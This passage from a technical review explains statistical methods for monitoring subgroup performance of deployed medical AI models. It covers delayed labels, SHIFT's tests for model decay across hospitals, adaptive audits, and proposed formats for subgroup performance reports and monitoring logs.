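DriftInspector suits tasks such as online advertising, where a click soon reveals whether a prediction was right. In medicine, correct answers can be delayed, expensive or unavailable, as Dolin, Li and colleagues point out in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025). They cite a review which found that only 9% of FDA-registered AI healthcare tools had a plan for surveillance after release.

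Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, followed four AI systems in use at a large healthcare organisation. Outcomes typically took one to three days to arrive for a system that predicted transfers to intensive care, and two to eight weeks for one that supported diagnosis in outpatient clinics. The outpatient system made 96,000 predictions over 18 to 24 months. At that rate, a group that made up 5% of predictions would take four to six weeks to accumulate the 260 cases that DriftInspector needs to detect a fall from 95% to 80%. The wait for diagnoses would delay the alarm until six to fourteen weeks after the fall, even if every patient eventually received a label.

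Some labels also depend on the model's output. If a warning leads doctors to treat a patient in time, the patient may not deteriorate, and the correct warning will then look like a false alarm.

One response is to use a substitute that arrives sooner. Dolin and colleagues mention billing codes, laboratory results and readmission within 30 days instead of 90. They warn that these substitutes can be noisy and may themselves become less reliable over time.

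Kopanitsa found that missing inputs and late data tended to increase before or alongside a decline in calibration, the match between predicted and actual risks. A hospital can measure missing inputs and late data immediately, and could count missing inputs separately for each monitored subgroup. An increase would be a reason to investigate, but would not show that predictions had become worse.

### Choosing which group to label next

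When the main obstacle is the cost of experts' time, a hospital can choose carefully what they label. Ha (2022), in *An Efficient Framework for Monitoring Subgroup Performance of Machine Learning Systems*, addresses the number of labels needed to find a model's worst subgroup. Labelling *K* cases in every combination of *n* attributes, where attribute *i* has *mᵢ* values, takes

K × m₁ × m₂ × … × mₙ labels

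Four attributes with five values each give 625 groups, so 50 labels per group would mean 31,250 labels.

Ha's framework uses Bayesian optimisation, a technique for finding the best or worst case when each measurement is expensive:

1. Experts label cases from a few groups, and the evaluator measures the model's performance in each.
2. A statistical model called a Gaussian process uses these results to predict performance in every other group, along with the uncertainty of each prediction.
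3. The framework picks the group with the highest expected improvement.
4. Experts label cases from that group, the evaluator updates the predictions, and the cycle continues until the labelling budget runs out.

When the metric is accuracy, the expected improvement for a group *x* is

EI(x) = E[max(0, lowest accuracy found so far − accuracy in x)]

Suppose the worst group so far has an accuracy of 78%. One unlabelled group has a predicted accuracy of 80%, give or take 2 points, and another has one of 84%, give or take 10 points. The expected improvement is about 0.2 points for the first and 1.7 for the second. The framework would label the second group next because its true accuracy could be far below 78%.

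The framework found the worst group after about 100 group evaluations on the Adult data and 50 to 70 on records of bicycle rentals. Random choice and exhaustive search took much longer. At 50 labels per group, 100 evaluations would require 5,000 labels.

However, 50 labels give an accuracy of 80% a standard error of about 6 points, so the group that looks worst may appear so partly by chance. The framework is also designed to find the worst group at one point in time. To learn whether the model's performance on a group has deteriorated, an evaluator would have to label new cases from that group later and compare the results. If an outcome takes 30 days to occur, the evaluator must also wait that long for labels, whatever the budget. The approach therefore suits X-rays, which a radiologist can label straight away, better than predictions about a patient's future.

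Later methods need fewer labels to estimate overall performance. Marsigli (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, divides cases into strata, samples some cases more heavily than others, and corrects for the uneven sampling. This is useful when errors are very rare. Using the monitored subgroups as strata would ensure that each subgroup received some labels.

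*Incremental Uncertainty-aware Performance Monitoring with Active Labeling Intervention* (Koebler, Decker and colleagues, 2025) goes further and estimates performance from old labels. It matches each new case to similar cases in the previous batch, and those to the batch before, until it reaches labelled data. It requests new labels only when the estimate becomes too uncertain. The method assumes that conditions change gradually and that similar inputs keep similar outcomes. The census example breaks the second assumption, because the women's pay rises while their recorded attributes stay the same. The method would carry their old incomes forward and could miss the change entirely.

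### Warnings without labels

Bissoto and colleagues propose using their label-free X-ray clusters to warn doctors about individual patients, and they present this as a way to support the surveillance that EU law requires. The fitted mixture calculates the probability that a new image belongs to each group *j* from its embedding *z* and the model's prediction *ŷ*:

P(j | z, ŷ) = P(j) × P(z | j) × P(ŷ | j)^γ / (sum of the same product over all 15 groups)

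If the most probable group had low accuracy in validation, the software warns the doctor. It can also show the group's metadata profile to help the doctor decide whether to override the model. But for A5, the warning would add little to the model's positive prediction.

The warning identifies patients in a group where the model was already weak at validation, so it cannot detect new deterioration. Suppose accuracy at validation was 70% in one cluster and 92% in another, and accuracy in the second has since fallen to 60%. The software would still warn only about patients in the first cluster.

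Without labels, a hospital can still track its mix of patients. If the cluster with 70% accuracy grows from 5% to 15% of patients and accuracy is 90% everywhere else, expected overall accuracy falls from 89% to 87%. This estimate is valid only if accuracy within each cluster stays the same.

The method also can't recognise a new kind of patient. The 15 group probabilities always add up to 1, so the software assigns every image to a group, however poorly it fits. If an image fits all 15 groups poorly but is a million times more likely under one than under the others, the software will assign it to that group with near certainty.

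The sum in the formula's denominator offers a partial remedy, because it is low when an image fits no group well. A hospital could review any image whose sum is lower than that of almost all validation images. This would work only if the embedding captures what is new about the patient. If CLIP embeds images of a new disease close to images of a known one, they would still be assigned to an existing cluster.

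Clustering could also reduce the number of labels DriftInspector's test needs. A hospital could sort all new patients into clusters without labels, then have experts label 100 random patients from each. With 15 clusters, each check would need 1,500 labels. If accuracy in one cluster fell from 190 of 200 to 80 of 100, the test statistic would be 3.5, above the Bonferroni-corrected threshold of about 2.9 for 15 groups.

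## Testing whether any subgroup got worse at a new site

A model that works well at one hospital can lose accuracy at another, and the loss can fall mostly on one group of patients. DriftInspector would check only the groups that its algorithm had listed from the training data. Singh, Xia and colleagues introduced SHIFT in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*. It tests whether the model got worse for any sufficiently large group, listed or not, and then which variables could explain the change. In one case, it led the researchers to a variable that two hospitals had extracted differently. A negative result is less informative than a positive one because the test can easily miss a moderate drop in accuracy for a small group.

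Singh and colleagues start from a model that predicts unplanned readmissions and is 85% accurate at one hospital and 83% at another. Accuracy would fall by this seemingly harmless amount if it dropped 20 points, to 65%, for a tenth of patients and stayed the same for everyone else (0.1 × 20 = 2).

### Two kinds of change

Covariate shift is a change in the distribution of patients' recorded features. Outcome shift is a change in how outcomes relate to those features, so that patients with identical records have different risks at the two hospitals.

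The distinction matters because the remedies differ. A standard correction for covariate shift is to retrain the model with more weight on the original patients who resemble the new ones. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (2026) describes a hypothetical sepsis model, moved from one hospital to another, for which this barely helps. The hospitals use different monitoring equipment, so the same patient produces different data at each, and the link the model learned between vital signs and sepsis no longer holds.

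SHIFT divides the rise in a group's error rate into two parts:

rise in group A = [E₁(Z₀ | A) − E₀(Z₀ | A)] + E₁(Z₁ − Z₀ | A)

Site 0 is the original site and site 1 is the new one. Z is the model's expected error rate for patients with given features, and E is an average over a site's patients in the group. The part in square brackets comes from covariate shift, and the rest comes from outcome shift. Here is the arithmetic for an invented group.

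| Patients in the group | Share, old site | Share, new site | Error rate, old site | Error rate, new site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With kidney disease | 20% | 60% | 30% | 40% |
| Without kidney disease | 80% | 40% | 10% | 10% |

The group's error rate is 14% at the old site and 28% at the new one. With the new mix of patients and the old error rates, it would be 22%. Covariate shift therefore accounts for 8 percentage points of the increase and outcome shift for 6. This split depends on the order of the steps. If the error rates were changed before the mix, covariate shift would account for 12 points and outcome shift for 2.

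The covariate part means that the group now contains more of the patients for whom the model was already less accurate, not that the model has become less accurate for any particular kind of patient.

### Does an affected group exist?

Before the analysis, a domain expert chooses a minimum group size and a tolerance, the largest fall in accuracy they are willing to ignore. The first stage of SHIFT then tests two null hypotheses. The first is that covariate shift does not lower accuracy by more than the tolerance in any group above the minimum size, and the second is the same for outcome shift. Rejecting either hypothesis indicates that the shift in question lowered accuracy by more than the tolerance in at least one such group.

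The tolerance is meant to prevent alarm fatigue, in which staff who receive many trivial alarms stop responding to any of them. Without it, more data would produce more trivial alarms. If a group has 16,000 patients at each site, a simple test would detect a fall from 85% to 84% about four times in five. With a tolerance of 5 points, a fall that small should rarely trigger an alarm, however many patients there are.

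A high tolerance can also hide harm. Singh and colleagues suggest that in healthcare even a change of 1 or 2 points might matter. The tolerance also applies to each kind of shift separately. With a tolerance of 10 points, neither test should flag the invented group above, even though its error rate has doubled.

Testing whether an affected group exists takes less data than finding all its members. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues made this argument for an earlier test (*Is this model reliable for everyone?*, 2023), which checks whether a model's predicted risks are wrong by more than a set tolerance in any subgroup of one population. They note that methods for identifying or correcting such groups typically need tens or hundreds of thousands of cases before their statistical guarantees apply.

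Their test first trains several models on part of the data to predict where the audited model's risks are too high or too low. It then ranks the remaining patients from largest to smallest predicted error and adds up their observed errors in that order, weighting each by the predicted error. If the total rises higher than chance allows, a poorly predicted group exists. When 4,000 to 8,000 patients were used to audit a model of one-year mortality at a San Francisco hospital, the test detected underestimated risks in up to 100% of repeated trials, more than five times the rate of the other methods. Follow-up plots pointed to patients under 60 with a predicted risk above 40%.

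The table shows how much precision the search needs in the readmission example, assuming a tolerance of 5 points, an 80% chance of detection, and an even split of the data between the search and the test.

| Group that the search finds | Fall in that group | Patients needed at each site |
|---|---|---|
| The whole affected tenth | 20 points | 2,000 |
| Half of the affected patients and nobody else | 20 points | 4,000 |
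| A tenth of patients, of whom half are affected | 10 points | 16,000 |

The test needs moderately more patients if the search misses many of those affected, and far more if it includes many who are unaffected. For comparison, showing that overall accuracy had fallen at all, from 85% to 83%, would take about 4,200 patients at each site.

### How SHIFT splits the data

SHIFT chooses a group on some patients and tests it on others, in four steps:

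1. It divides each site's data into two parts.
2. On one part, it fits models that predict outcomes at each site, and from these it estimates each patient's expected error rate at both.
3. For outcome shift, it puts every patient whose estimated rise in error exceeds the tolerance into a candidate group.
4. On the other part, it tests whether the rise in that group really exceeds the tolerance.

The evaluator does not need to correct for the many groups the search could have picked, because only one is tested. But if the search picks a poor candidate, SHIFT can miss a real problem.

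Errors in the fitted models still cause some bias after splitting, so SHIFT adds a correction for them. In a simulation with covariate shift alone, the uncorrected version wrongly detected outcome shift, while the corrected version kept the false alarm rate at about the intended 5%.

The search for covariate shift can also mislead because it favours groups that combine difficult patients who have become more common with easy patients who have become rarer. Suppose the model's error rate is 30% for the difficult half of patients and 10% for the easy half. Sex has no effect on errors, but the share of men rises from 50% to 70%. In a group made up of difficult men and easy women, the error rate rises from 20% to 24%, although nothing that affects errors has changed. SHIFT reduces this problem by dropping features that do not correlate with the model's errors before it runs the covariate test.

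### Which variables could explain the change

If the first stage finds a problem, the second tests whether a change in a few variables is enough to explain it. The evaluator supplies candidate variables, such as age, laboratory results or the number of emergency visits. For covariate shift, the proposed explanation is that only the chosen variables have a new distribution, and all other features depend on them as before. For outcome shift, it is that outcomes at the new site depend only on the chosen variables and the risk the patient would have had at the old site.

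The null hypothesis is now that the candidate explanation is adequate, meaning it leaves no more than the tolerance unexplained in every large enough group. Suppose accuracy in a group falls by 15 points and the tolerance is 5. If a change in emergency visits predicts a fall of 13 points, only 2 are unexplained, so that explanation is adequate for this group. If a change in age predicts a fall of 3, the remaining 12 exceed the tolerance, and with enough data the test will reject that explanation.

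SHIFT therefore keeps a candidate when its test is not significant. With large samples, this rule discards a correct explanation at most 5% of the time. With small samples, the tests reject few candidates, so poor explanations are kept too. In one simulation, the corrected tests tended to keep more candidates than necessary. Singh and colleagues consider this acceptable if missing a possible fix is worse than checking an extra one. An expert still has to establish which remaining candidate is the real cause.

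### Simulations

To test the first stage, the researchers generated 2,000 cases per site and changed either the outcomes or the features in a way that affected a small group. In the outcome simulation, the group made up 7.8% of cases, and overall accuracy fell by only half a point. They compared SHIFT with two general tests for differences between datasets, KCI and MMD.

| Simulated change | SHIFT | KCI | MMD |
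|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome shift | 56% | 26% | 6% |
| Covariate shift | 94% | 0% | 46% |

SHIFT detected the most changes, though it still missed nearly half of the outcome shifts. It detected the covariate shift 94% of the time but recovered the affected group with only 41.9% accuracy, which also supports the argument that detecting that a group is affected is easier than locating it.

For the second stage, the researchers generated 8,000 cases per site and changed two variables, one of them too little to matter. SHIFT typically kept only the important variable, for both kinds of shift. Three comparison methods for covariate shift flagged both variables, because they test whether a variable has changed, not whether the change affects the model's accuracy.

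### Health insurance in two states

The first real dataset comes from the 2018 American Community Survey. Singh and colleagues trained a small neural network on Nebraska residents to predict who had public health insurance, then applied it to Louisiana residents. Accuracy fell by 13.7 points. Public coverage was more common in Louisiana (40.4%) than in Nebraska (19.9%).

With the tolerance and the minimum size both set to 5%, SHIFT found both kinds of shift. The group from the outcome test made up 50.6% of the Louisiana data, and its accuracy fell by 19.4 points. The readable summary described people who were unemployed or whose parents were outside the labour force. In the second stage, demographic variables such as age, sex and marital status could explain both shifts.

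The researchers then fitted a new model to the old model's predictions and the demographic variables, and used it only for the detected group. They compared this targeted correction with two updates that applied to everyone, one using all features and one using only the employment variables that a rival method had picked. The table gives AUROCs on 2,440 other Louisiana residents.

| Update | Everyone | Group found by SHIFT | Group harmed by full retraining |
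|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.692 | 0.590 | Not reported |
| Retraining on all features | 0.730 | 0.673 | 0.418 |
| Retraining on employment variables | 0.730 | 0.649 | Not reported |
| Targeted correction | 0.748 | 0.677 | 0.664 |

The correction clearly improved on the original model, but its advantage over full retraining is less certain. The corrected and retrained models differ by only 0.004 in the group found by SHIFT, and their overall confidence intervals overlap (0.728–0.768 and 0.710–0.750).

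The large difference in the last column also needs caution, because the researchers used SHIFT to find a group where full retraining did worse than the original model. This choice favours the targeted correction, which leaves the original model unchanged outside the group that SHIFT first detected. The intervals in that column are also wide and overlap. The experiment makes a reasonable case for correcting only the affected group, but a fair comparison would use groups chosen without reference to either update.

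### Readmission at two hospitals

The hospital study used a model that predicts whether patients with heart failure will return within 30 days of discharge. Singh and colleagues trained it at an academic hospital and applied it to a safety-net hospital, which treats patients regardless of their ability to pay. They ran SHIFT on 7,468 patients from the academic hospital and 6,515 from the safety-net hospital, with a tolerance of 2 points and a minimum subgroup size of 5%.

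Overall accuracy fell by 6.1 points. SHIFT found both kinds of shift, and accuracy fell by 15.4 points in the group from the covariate test, which made up 41.8% of the safety-net patients. The summary described patients with many emergency visits. The number of emergency visits was also the leading explanation for both kinds of shift. When the same variable leads both, its definition may have changed. The researchers found that the two hospitals had extracted the number differently. After they corrected the difference, the covariate test was no longer significant.

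This is the best evidence that SHIFT can be useful in practice, because it helped find a specific, fixable fault. But a non-significant result does not show that covariate shift no longer mattered, and the paper does not report how much accuracy the correction restored.

The fall in accuracy may also have a simpler explanation: the readmission rate was 18.5% at the safety-net hospital, compared with 12.4% at the academic hospital. A model that predicted "no readmission" for every patient would lose exactly 6.1 points of accuracy between the two. The real model may have flagged very few patients, in which case most of its fall in accuracy would reflect the higher readmission rate. The hospital would still miss more readmissions, but recalibration or a lower threshold might be enough to fix that. Comparing AUROCs at the two hospitals, overall and within the detected group, would show whether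 the model had also become worse at ranking patients.

In both studies, the researchers produced the readable descriptions afterwards, as summaries of the groups. SHIFT defines its groups through the fitted models, and a separate algorithm then searches for short rules that roughly match the members. As with the image clusters, the 15.4-point fall applies to the detected group, not to everyone who fits the description.

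SHIFT can also compare two kinds of input at one site. The researchers applied it to a model that detects toxic online comments. The model was 1.3 points less accurate on comments that mention women than on the rest. SHIFT found covariate shift but no significant outcome shift (p = 0.83). The researchers used a language model and their own reading to examine the affected group, and found that its comments mentioning women more often discussed politics, society, race and identity. They did not test a correction.

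### Labels and negative results

The outcome test requires correct outcomes from both sites, so a hospital can't run it until the new site's outcomes are available. The covariate test requires outcomes only from the original site, because it applies the error rates measured there to the new patients. A hospital could therefore run the covariate test as soon as it had enough patient records, but the test would not detect outcome shift.

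Measuring changes in the inputs is a poor substitute for using labels to check whether a model got worse. *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model* (2026) reports on a tumour-classification model at two new sites. The images at both differed greatly from those at the original site, but performance fell substantially at only one.

Even with labels, a negative result may reflect too little data. Singh and colleagues recommend setting the minimum subgroup size so that the smallest group of interest has at least 100 cases. If that minimum is 5% of patients, 2,000 patients are needed. Using half of the 100 cases for the search leaves 50 for the test. If accuracy in the group was 85% at the old site and the tolerance is 5 points, accuracy would have to fall by about 26 points for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting the decline, even if the search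 found exactly the right patients and the group had 50 test cases at each site.

A newer test can reach an answer with fewer labels by using earlier results to choose which case to label next. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues tried it in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) on a language-model system that extracts social information, such as housing problems, from clinical notes. The system agreed with human annotators 88% of the time overall, but only 58% in its worst category. The researchers tested whether agreement fell below 83% in any group that made up at least 5% of cases.

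The simplest version works like a series of bets. A score starts at 1, and the auditor bets that agreement in a suspected group is below 83%, for example 73%. Each error multiplies the score by 0.27/0.17, or about 1.59, and each correct answer multiplies it by 0.73/0.83, or about 0.88. If every large enough group meets the 83% minimum, the score has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, no matter which groups the auditor chooses or when the auditor stops. In a group with 58% agreement, the score would typically reach 20 after about 25 cases.

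This test compares performance with a fixed minimum, so it needs no data from the original site but cannot show whether a weakness is new. It also has a separate rule for declaring that a system has passed, but how informative a pass is depends on how well the audit searched for weak subgroups. In simulations where the system performed poorly for a subgroup, audits with a fixed sampling plan often passed it because they rarely sampled enough of that subgroup. Zhou and colleagues warn against treating such a pass as evidence that the system works for everyone.

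## What a performance report with discovered subgroups would contain

The closest thing to a worked example is a table in the 2026 chest X-ray study by Bissoto and colleagues, who propose it as a supplement to the usual table of named groups. Each of the 15 discovered groups has a row with four metrics, a short description and an icon showing whether the group's distinguishing features concern the patient, how the image was taken or the model's scores. In the three rows below, the figure after each ± sign is half the width of the 95% confidence interval.

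| Group | Category | Description | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A0 | Patient | High BMI, males | 0.89 ± 0.03 | 0.10 ± 0.10 | 0.95 ± 0.02 | 0.77 ± 0.06 |
| A5 | Model | Positive predictions | 0.61 ± 0.03 | 0.98 ± 0.01 | 0.02 ± 0.01 | 0.67 ± 0.03 |
| A10 | Patient, image, model | Positive predictions, back-to-front view, pacemaker, Pacific Islander | 0.76 ± 0.06 | 0.77 ± 0.09 | 0.76 ± 0.07 | 0.87 ± 0.05 |

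The table leaves out how many images each group contains and how many of them show an enlarged heart. It also has no results for the images outside each group, or for the validation images used to define the groups. The paper gives group sizes and prevalences elsewhere, but only as ranges and as bars in a chart.

A reader can estimate some of the counts from the widths of the intervals. A0's sensitivity of 0.10 must be based on about 40 enlarged hearts, of which the model detected about four. A10 has about 230 images, and about 85 of them show an enlarged heart. With two more columns for the counts, readers would not have to estimate them.

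Counts also help readers catch mistakes. In the paper's table of named groups, the row for patients with oedema gives a sensitivity of 0.47, a specificity of 0.10 and an accuracy of 0.80. These figures can't all be right, because accuracy is a weighted mean of sensitivity and specificity and must lie between them. The row for patients with a lung lesion has the same error. The printed specificities, 0.10 and 0.03, are probably false positive rates, which would make the true specificities 0.90 and 0.97.

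The row for patients with a pneumothorax is harder to correct. The interval for its sensitivity is ±0.25, about what you would expect if only a dozen images showed an enlarged heart. But the group has 1,696 images, and the paper's range of prevalences implies that at least 10% of them show one, which would make the interval about ±0.07. If the table also listed the number of positive cases in each group, readers could tell which figure is wrong.

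The comparison group matters too. The model's accuracy for patients over 60 is 0.84, which is 3 points below the overall figure but 7 points below the 0.91 for younger patients. The older patients make up 55% of the images, so they pull the overall figure towards their own. If a group makes up a share *w* of the data,

gap from the overall accuracy = (1 − *w*) × gap from everyone else

A report that compares groups only with the overall figure will therefore understate the gaps for large groups.

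### What other published tables add

The studies of hospital records and language-model errors also published tables of groups, and each includes something that the X-ray table lacks.

| | Bissoto and colleagues | Subbaswamy and colleagues | Repantis and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group sizes | Range and chart only | Yes | No |
| Result outside the group | No | No, only a fixed minimum | Yes |
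| Discovery and holdout results | Holdout only | Same data for both | Both |
| Confidence intervals | Yes | Yes | No |
| Metrics | Four | AUROC | Error rate |
| Groups that failed the test | Included | Left out | Left out, but counted |

Each group also needs a permanent identifier and an exact rule for who belongs to it. Without them, a hospital that wanted to check its own patients could easily check the wrong ones. Two of the 13 groups in the hospital table share one description. The worst group, patients with anaemia and nonspecific lung disease, is number 1 in that table but "subgroup 2" in the caption of the retraining chart.

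Model cards do not seem to report discovered groups yet. The closest recent evaluation reports groups for which a model works best. *Quantitative assessment of neonatal health using dried blood spot metabolite profiles* (Chang, Reiss and colleagues, 2026) describes a score that predicts four serious complications in very premature babies from routine blood tests. The researchers trained the score on data from California, where their cohort had 13,536 babies. They then searched for groups, defined by levels of substances in the blood, in which the score best separated sick babies from healthy ones, and the groups they found covered about 20% of the babies. They measured performance again in a holdout set and found common risk groups in a separate cohort of 3,299 babies in Ontario.

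A developer could use such a search to narrow a model's intended use. Siegl and colleagues imagine a model that performs well for male teenagers, so practitioners might use it only for them. The report would also have to give results for everyone else, who make up about 80% of babies in the newborn study. A doctor needs to know how uninformative the score is for those babies.

### A fuller report

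The format below combines ideas from these tables and from research on audits. No regulator has adopted it, and nobody has tested it. It has a table of named groups, a discovery protocol, and a table of discovered groups with a status and an action for each. The chest X-ray figures are filled in as an example, and a dash marks a figure missing from the paper.

The named groups come first. The developer chooses them before seeing any results and reports every one, including those with no gap.

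| Named group | Images | Positive cases | Sensitivity | Specificity | Sensitivity outside the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 9,127 | – | 0.46 ± 0.03 | 0.93 ± 0.01 | 0.48 |
| Patients over 60 | 12,229 | – | 0.45 ± 0.02 | 0.92 ± 0.01 | 0.51 |
| Black patients | 1,164 | – | 0.60 ± 0.06 | 0.89 ± 0.02 | – |
| Pacific Islander patients | – | – | – | – | – |

The last row is empty because the paper's table has rows only for White, Black and Asian patients. Yet "Pacific Islander" was the only ethnicity significantly linked to a discovered group (A10). This suggests adding a row for Pacific Islander patients to the next version of the named table, even if the group turns out to be too small to assess.

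The next part of the report is the protocol, which the developer should finalize and date before the search. A protocol filled in for the X-ray study would still lack many details that a reader would have to ask for.

| Protocol item | Chest X-ray study |
|---|---|
| Model and threshold | Network that detects enlarged hearts; positive above a score of 0.5 |
| Discovery and holdout data | 22,263 and 22,281 images |
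| Could one patient have images in both? | – |
| Features | CLIP embeddings and the model's predictions |
| Method and settings | Simplified Domino, 15 groups, γ = 10 (value from the 2025 study) |
| Other searches | One with BiomedCLIP, reported in full |
| Random seeds | – |
| Minimum group size | – (the smallest group has 223 images) |
| Comparison and correction | Each group against all other images, with a Bonferroni correction |
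| Date the protocol was fixed | – |

The code is public, so a determined reader could probably fill some of these gaps.

The report would state the random seeds used, because a different seed can change which group looks worst. Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, repeated fairness audits of models that predict income, employment and other outcomes from US census surveys. When two runs differed only in their seed, the worst-off combination of race and sex changed 58% of the time. The seed also determined which records the audit sampled, so this figure reflects variation from sampling as well as randomness in the algorithm.

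Those groups had fixed definitions. Clusters are unlikely to be more stable, because their members can also change from run to run. The developer should repeat the search with several seeds and report how often each group reappears. Bissoto and colleagues' 2025 study averaged results over several seeds, but the 2026 table shows a single set of 15 groups.

Tomar proposes nine items that every fairness audit should disclose, including the identity of the worst-off group and how often it changes. An auditor can produce most of them from existing figures and one rerun with a new seed.

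A minimum group size can remove the worst-performing groups from a report. According to Tomar, New York City's rules for auditing hiring software let auditors leave out categories that make up less than 2% of the data. In the X-ray test set, 2% is 446 images, so that minimum would exclude A10. In the hospital study, 2% is 1,220 patients, which would exclude eight of the 13 groups, including the five worst. A minimum number of positive cases makes more sense, because that number determines how precisely sensitivity can be measured.

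The comparison group also needs a minimum size. Repantis and colleagues excluded one property from their MuSiQue audit because 141 of the 150 questions had it, which left only nine for comparison. A report should list such exclusions.

The report should also record changes of plan, because readers cannot judge a change they don't know about. For example, Repantis and colleagues replaced an early version of their selection rule and disclosed that the main findings stayed the same while some simulation results changed.

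The table of discovered groups follows. Its statuses are judgements based on the published intervals, not labels from the paper.

| Group | Positive cases | Discovery result | Holdout result | Outside the group | Status | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A5, positive predictions | – | – | AUROC 0.67 ± 0.03 | – | Confirmed, but probably a product of sorting by prediction | Specialist review suggested |
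| A10, pacemakers and others | – | – | Specificity 0.76 ± 0.07 | – | Confirmed; cause untested | Retrained; gain too small to confirm |
| A6, no description | – | – | Sensitivity 0.22 ± 0.04 | – | Confirmed, unexplained | Specialist review and use as a hard test suggested |
| A4, support devices | – | – | Sensitivity 0.39 ± 0.18 | – | Not confirmed | – |

"Confirmed" here means that the difference in the holdout data is too large to be chance after correcting for the number of groups. A confirmed group can still be unexplained, because the cause of the difference may be unknown.

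Readers need the discovery column to see how much a gap shrank on new data. In the language-model study's audit of table questions, the gap for long lookup chains fell from 67 points on the discovery data to 48 on new data. In the separate LongBench v2 audit, the gap for texts dense in named entities fell from 36 points to 5. Someone who saw only the discovery figures would have taken both patterns seriously.

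### Reporting that a search found nothing

A4's sensitivity is 8 points below the overall figure. The difference is not significant, but that means very little with only about 25 positive cases. The table gives the smallest drop from a sensitivity of 0.47 that a test of 15 groups would detect 80% of the time, assuming a Bonferroni correction and a precisely known overall figure.

| Positive cases in the group | Smallest detectable fall |
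|---|---|
| 25 (about the number in A4) | 35 points |
| 40 (A0) | 28 points |
| 85 (A10) | 20 points |
| 350 | 10 points |

An honest entry for A4 would read, "The test did not confirm a difference, but it would probably have missed any fall smaller than 35 points." A report on a search that confirms no groups would likewise state the size of fall that the test would probably have missed. These limits apply only to the final test and assume that the search has already gathered the right patients into one group. A search that scatters them will miss larger failures too.

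### Comparing like with like

A performance gap between two groups can come from differences between the patients as well as from the model. *Paradoxical inflation of prediction model performance measures in minority patient subgroups* (Ladhania, Ho and colleagues, 2026) examines a model that predicts persistent opioid use after surgery. Its AUROC was 0.93 for Black patients and 0.86 for White patients (p = 0.004). The researchers had expected the model to perform worse for Black patients, because fewer than 5% of the patients were Black and earlier studies had found that Black patients receive worse treatment for pain.

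They compared the groups again after matching patients by propensity score, which here is the estimated probability that a patient is Black, given characteristics such as age, pain, other illnesses and previous prescriptions. They did not use the outcome to estimate the score. They paired each Black patient in the test data with the one or two White patients whose scores were closest, and left the model unchanged.

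| Patients | AUROC (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Black patients | 0.93 (0.88–0.97) |
| All White patients | 0.86 (0.85–0.88) |
| White patients, one match each | 0.88 (0.83–0.94) |
| White patients, two matches each | 0.89 (0.86–0.93) |

The gap shrank from nearly 7 points to about 4 or 5. Ladhania and colleagues attribute this to risk varying more among the Black patients than among the White patients, which gave the model more of the easy comparisons that raise an AUROC. A second opioid model showed a similar pattern, although its original gap (0.71 against 0.59) was not significant.

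After matching, the difference between Black and White patients was no longer significant. This is weak evidence that the groups are equal, because matching discarded most of the White patients and so widened the interval for those who remained. The change in the size of the gap suggests that the recorded characteristics explain between a third and a half of it.

The AUROC was high for Black patients partly because more of them were at high risk, so it was not good news for them. Persistent opioid use developed in 26% of Black patients, compared with 20% of White patients. Ladhania and colleagues recommend that anyone who compares AUROCs between groups also report a matched analysis.

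An evaluator can weight patients instead of discarding them, as *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* suggests. Suppose a model detects 80% of severe cases and 40% of mild cases in both group A and group B. Severe cases make up 70% of the sick patients in A and 30% in B, so sensitivity is 68% in A and 52% in B. To give B the same mix as A, the evaluator multiplies the weight of each severe case in B by 70/30 and each mild case by 30/70. B's sensitivity then rises to 68%, the same as A's.

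Weighting costs precision. The usual formula for the effective number of cases is

(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

With these weights, 100 sick patients in group B provide about as much information as 57 unweighted ones.

The right adjustment depends on why the groups differ. The same paper works through several cases for models that do not use group membership as an input:

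- If patients with the same recorded features have the same risk in both groups, weighting on those features removes the gap.
- If the disease looks the same in both groups but is more common in one, sensitivity and specificity should match without any weighting.
- If patients with the same features have different risks in the two groups, neither approach need close the gap.

The paper warns that both raw and adjusted comparisons may be invalid if the data do not represent the patients on whom doctors will use the model.

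An adjustment can also hide a real fault. If pacemakers cause the false alarms in A10, comparing its members only with other pacemaker patients would remove the gap, but the patients would still get the false alarms. The report should therefore give the raw gap first, then the adjusted gap with the variables used for the adjustment and the effective number of cases.

### From report to monitoring log

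The developer can turn the same table into a monitoring log by adding a date, the number of new cases and a threshold for action. The example below follows A10 at a hospital that takes 2,000 chest X-rays a month and eventually learns the correct answer for each. The first result is real and the later ones are hypothetical. A10 makes up about 1% of images, so the hospital would see about 13 A10 images without an enlarged heart each month.

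| Month | Group | New cases without the disease | Result | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A10 | – | Specificity 0.76 | Carry forward; investigate if below 0.68 in at least 150 cases |
| 6 | A10 | 77 | Specificity 0.73 | Too few cases; carry forward |
| 12 | A10 | 154 | Specificity 0.66 | Investigate |
| 12 | N1, from a new search | 400 | Specificity 0.81 | Freeze the definition and test it on later patients |
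| 24 | N1 | 390 | Specificity 0.93 | Not confirmed; keep in the record |

If A10's true specificity had stayed at 0.76, the specificity measured in 154 cases would fall below 0.68 about 1% of the time. The hospital needs a year to collect that many cases, but pooling data from ten similar hospitals would cut that to about five weeks.

Ardic and Dinc suggest reviewing most devices monthly, and riskier or newly updated ones more often. They give example thresholds for software that estimates blood flow in the heart's arteries from CT scans. Its positive predictive value should lie between 0.75 and 0.85. A fall below 0.72 over at least 50 consecutive cases, or over two review cycles, might trigger an investigation. A statistically significant fall below 0.70 might lead to recalibration or limited retraining.

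Those numbers would produce many false alarms. If the true value stayed at 0.80, the value measured in a sample of 50 flagged patients would fall below 0.72 about 6% of the time. A hospital that checked a new sample of 50 every month would start at least one needless investigation in about half of all years. The review offers the figures only as an illustration, and a hospital should run this calculation before choosing its own figures.

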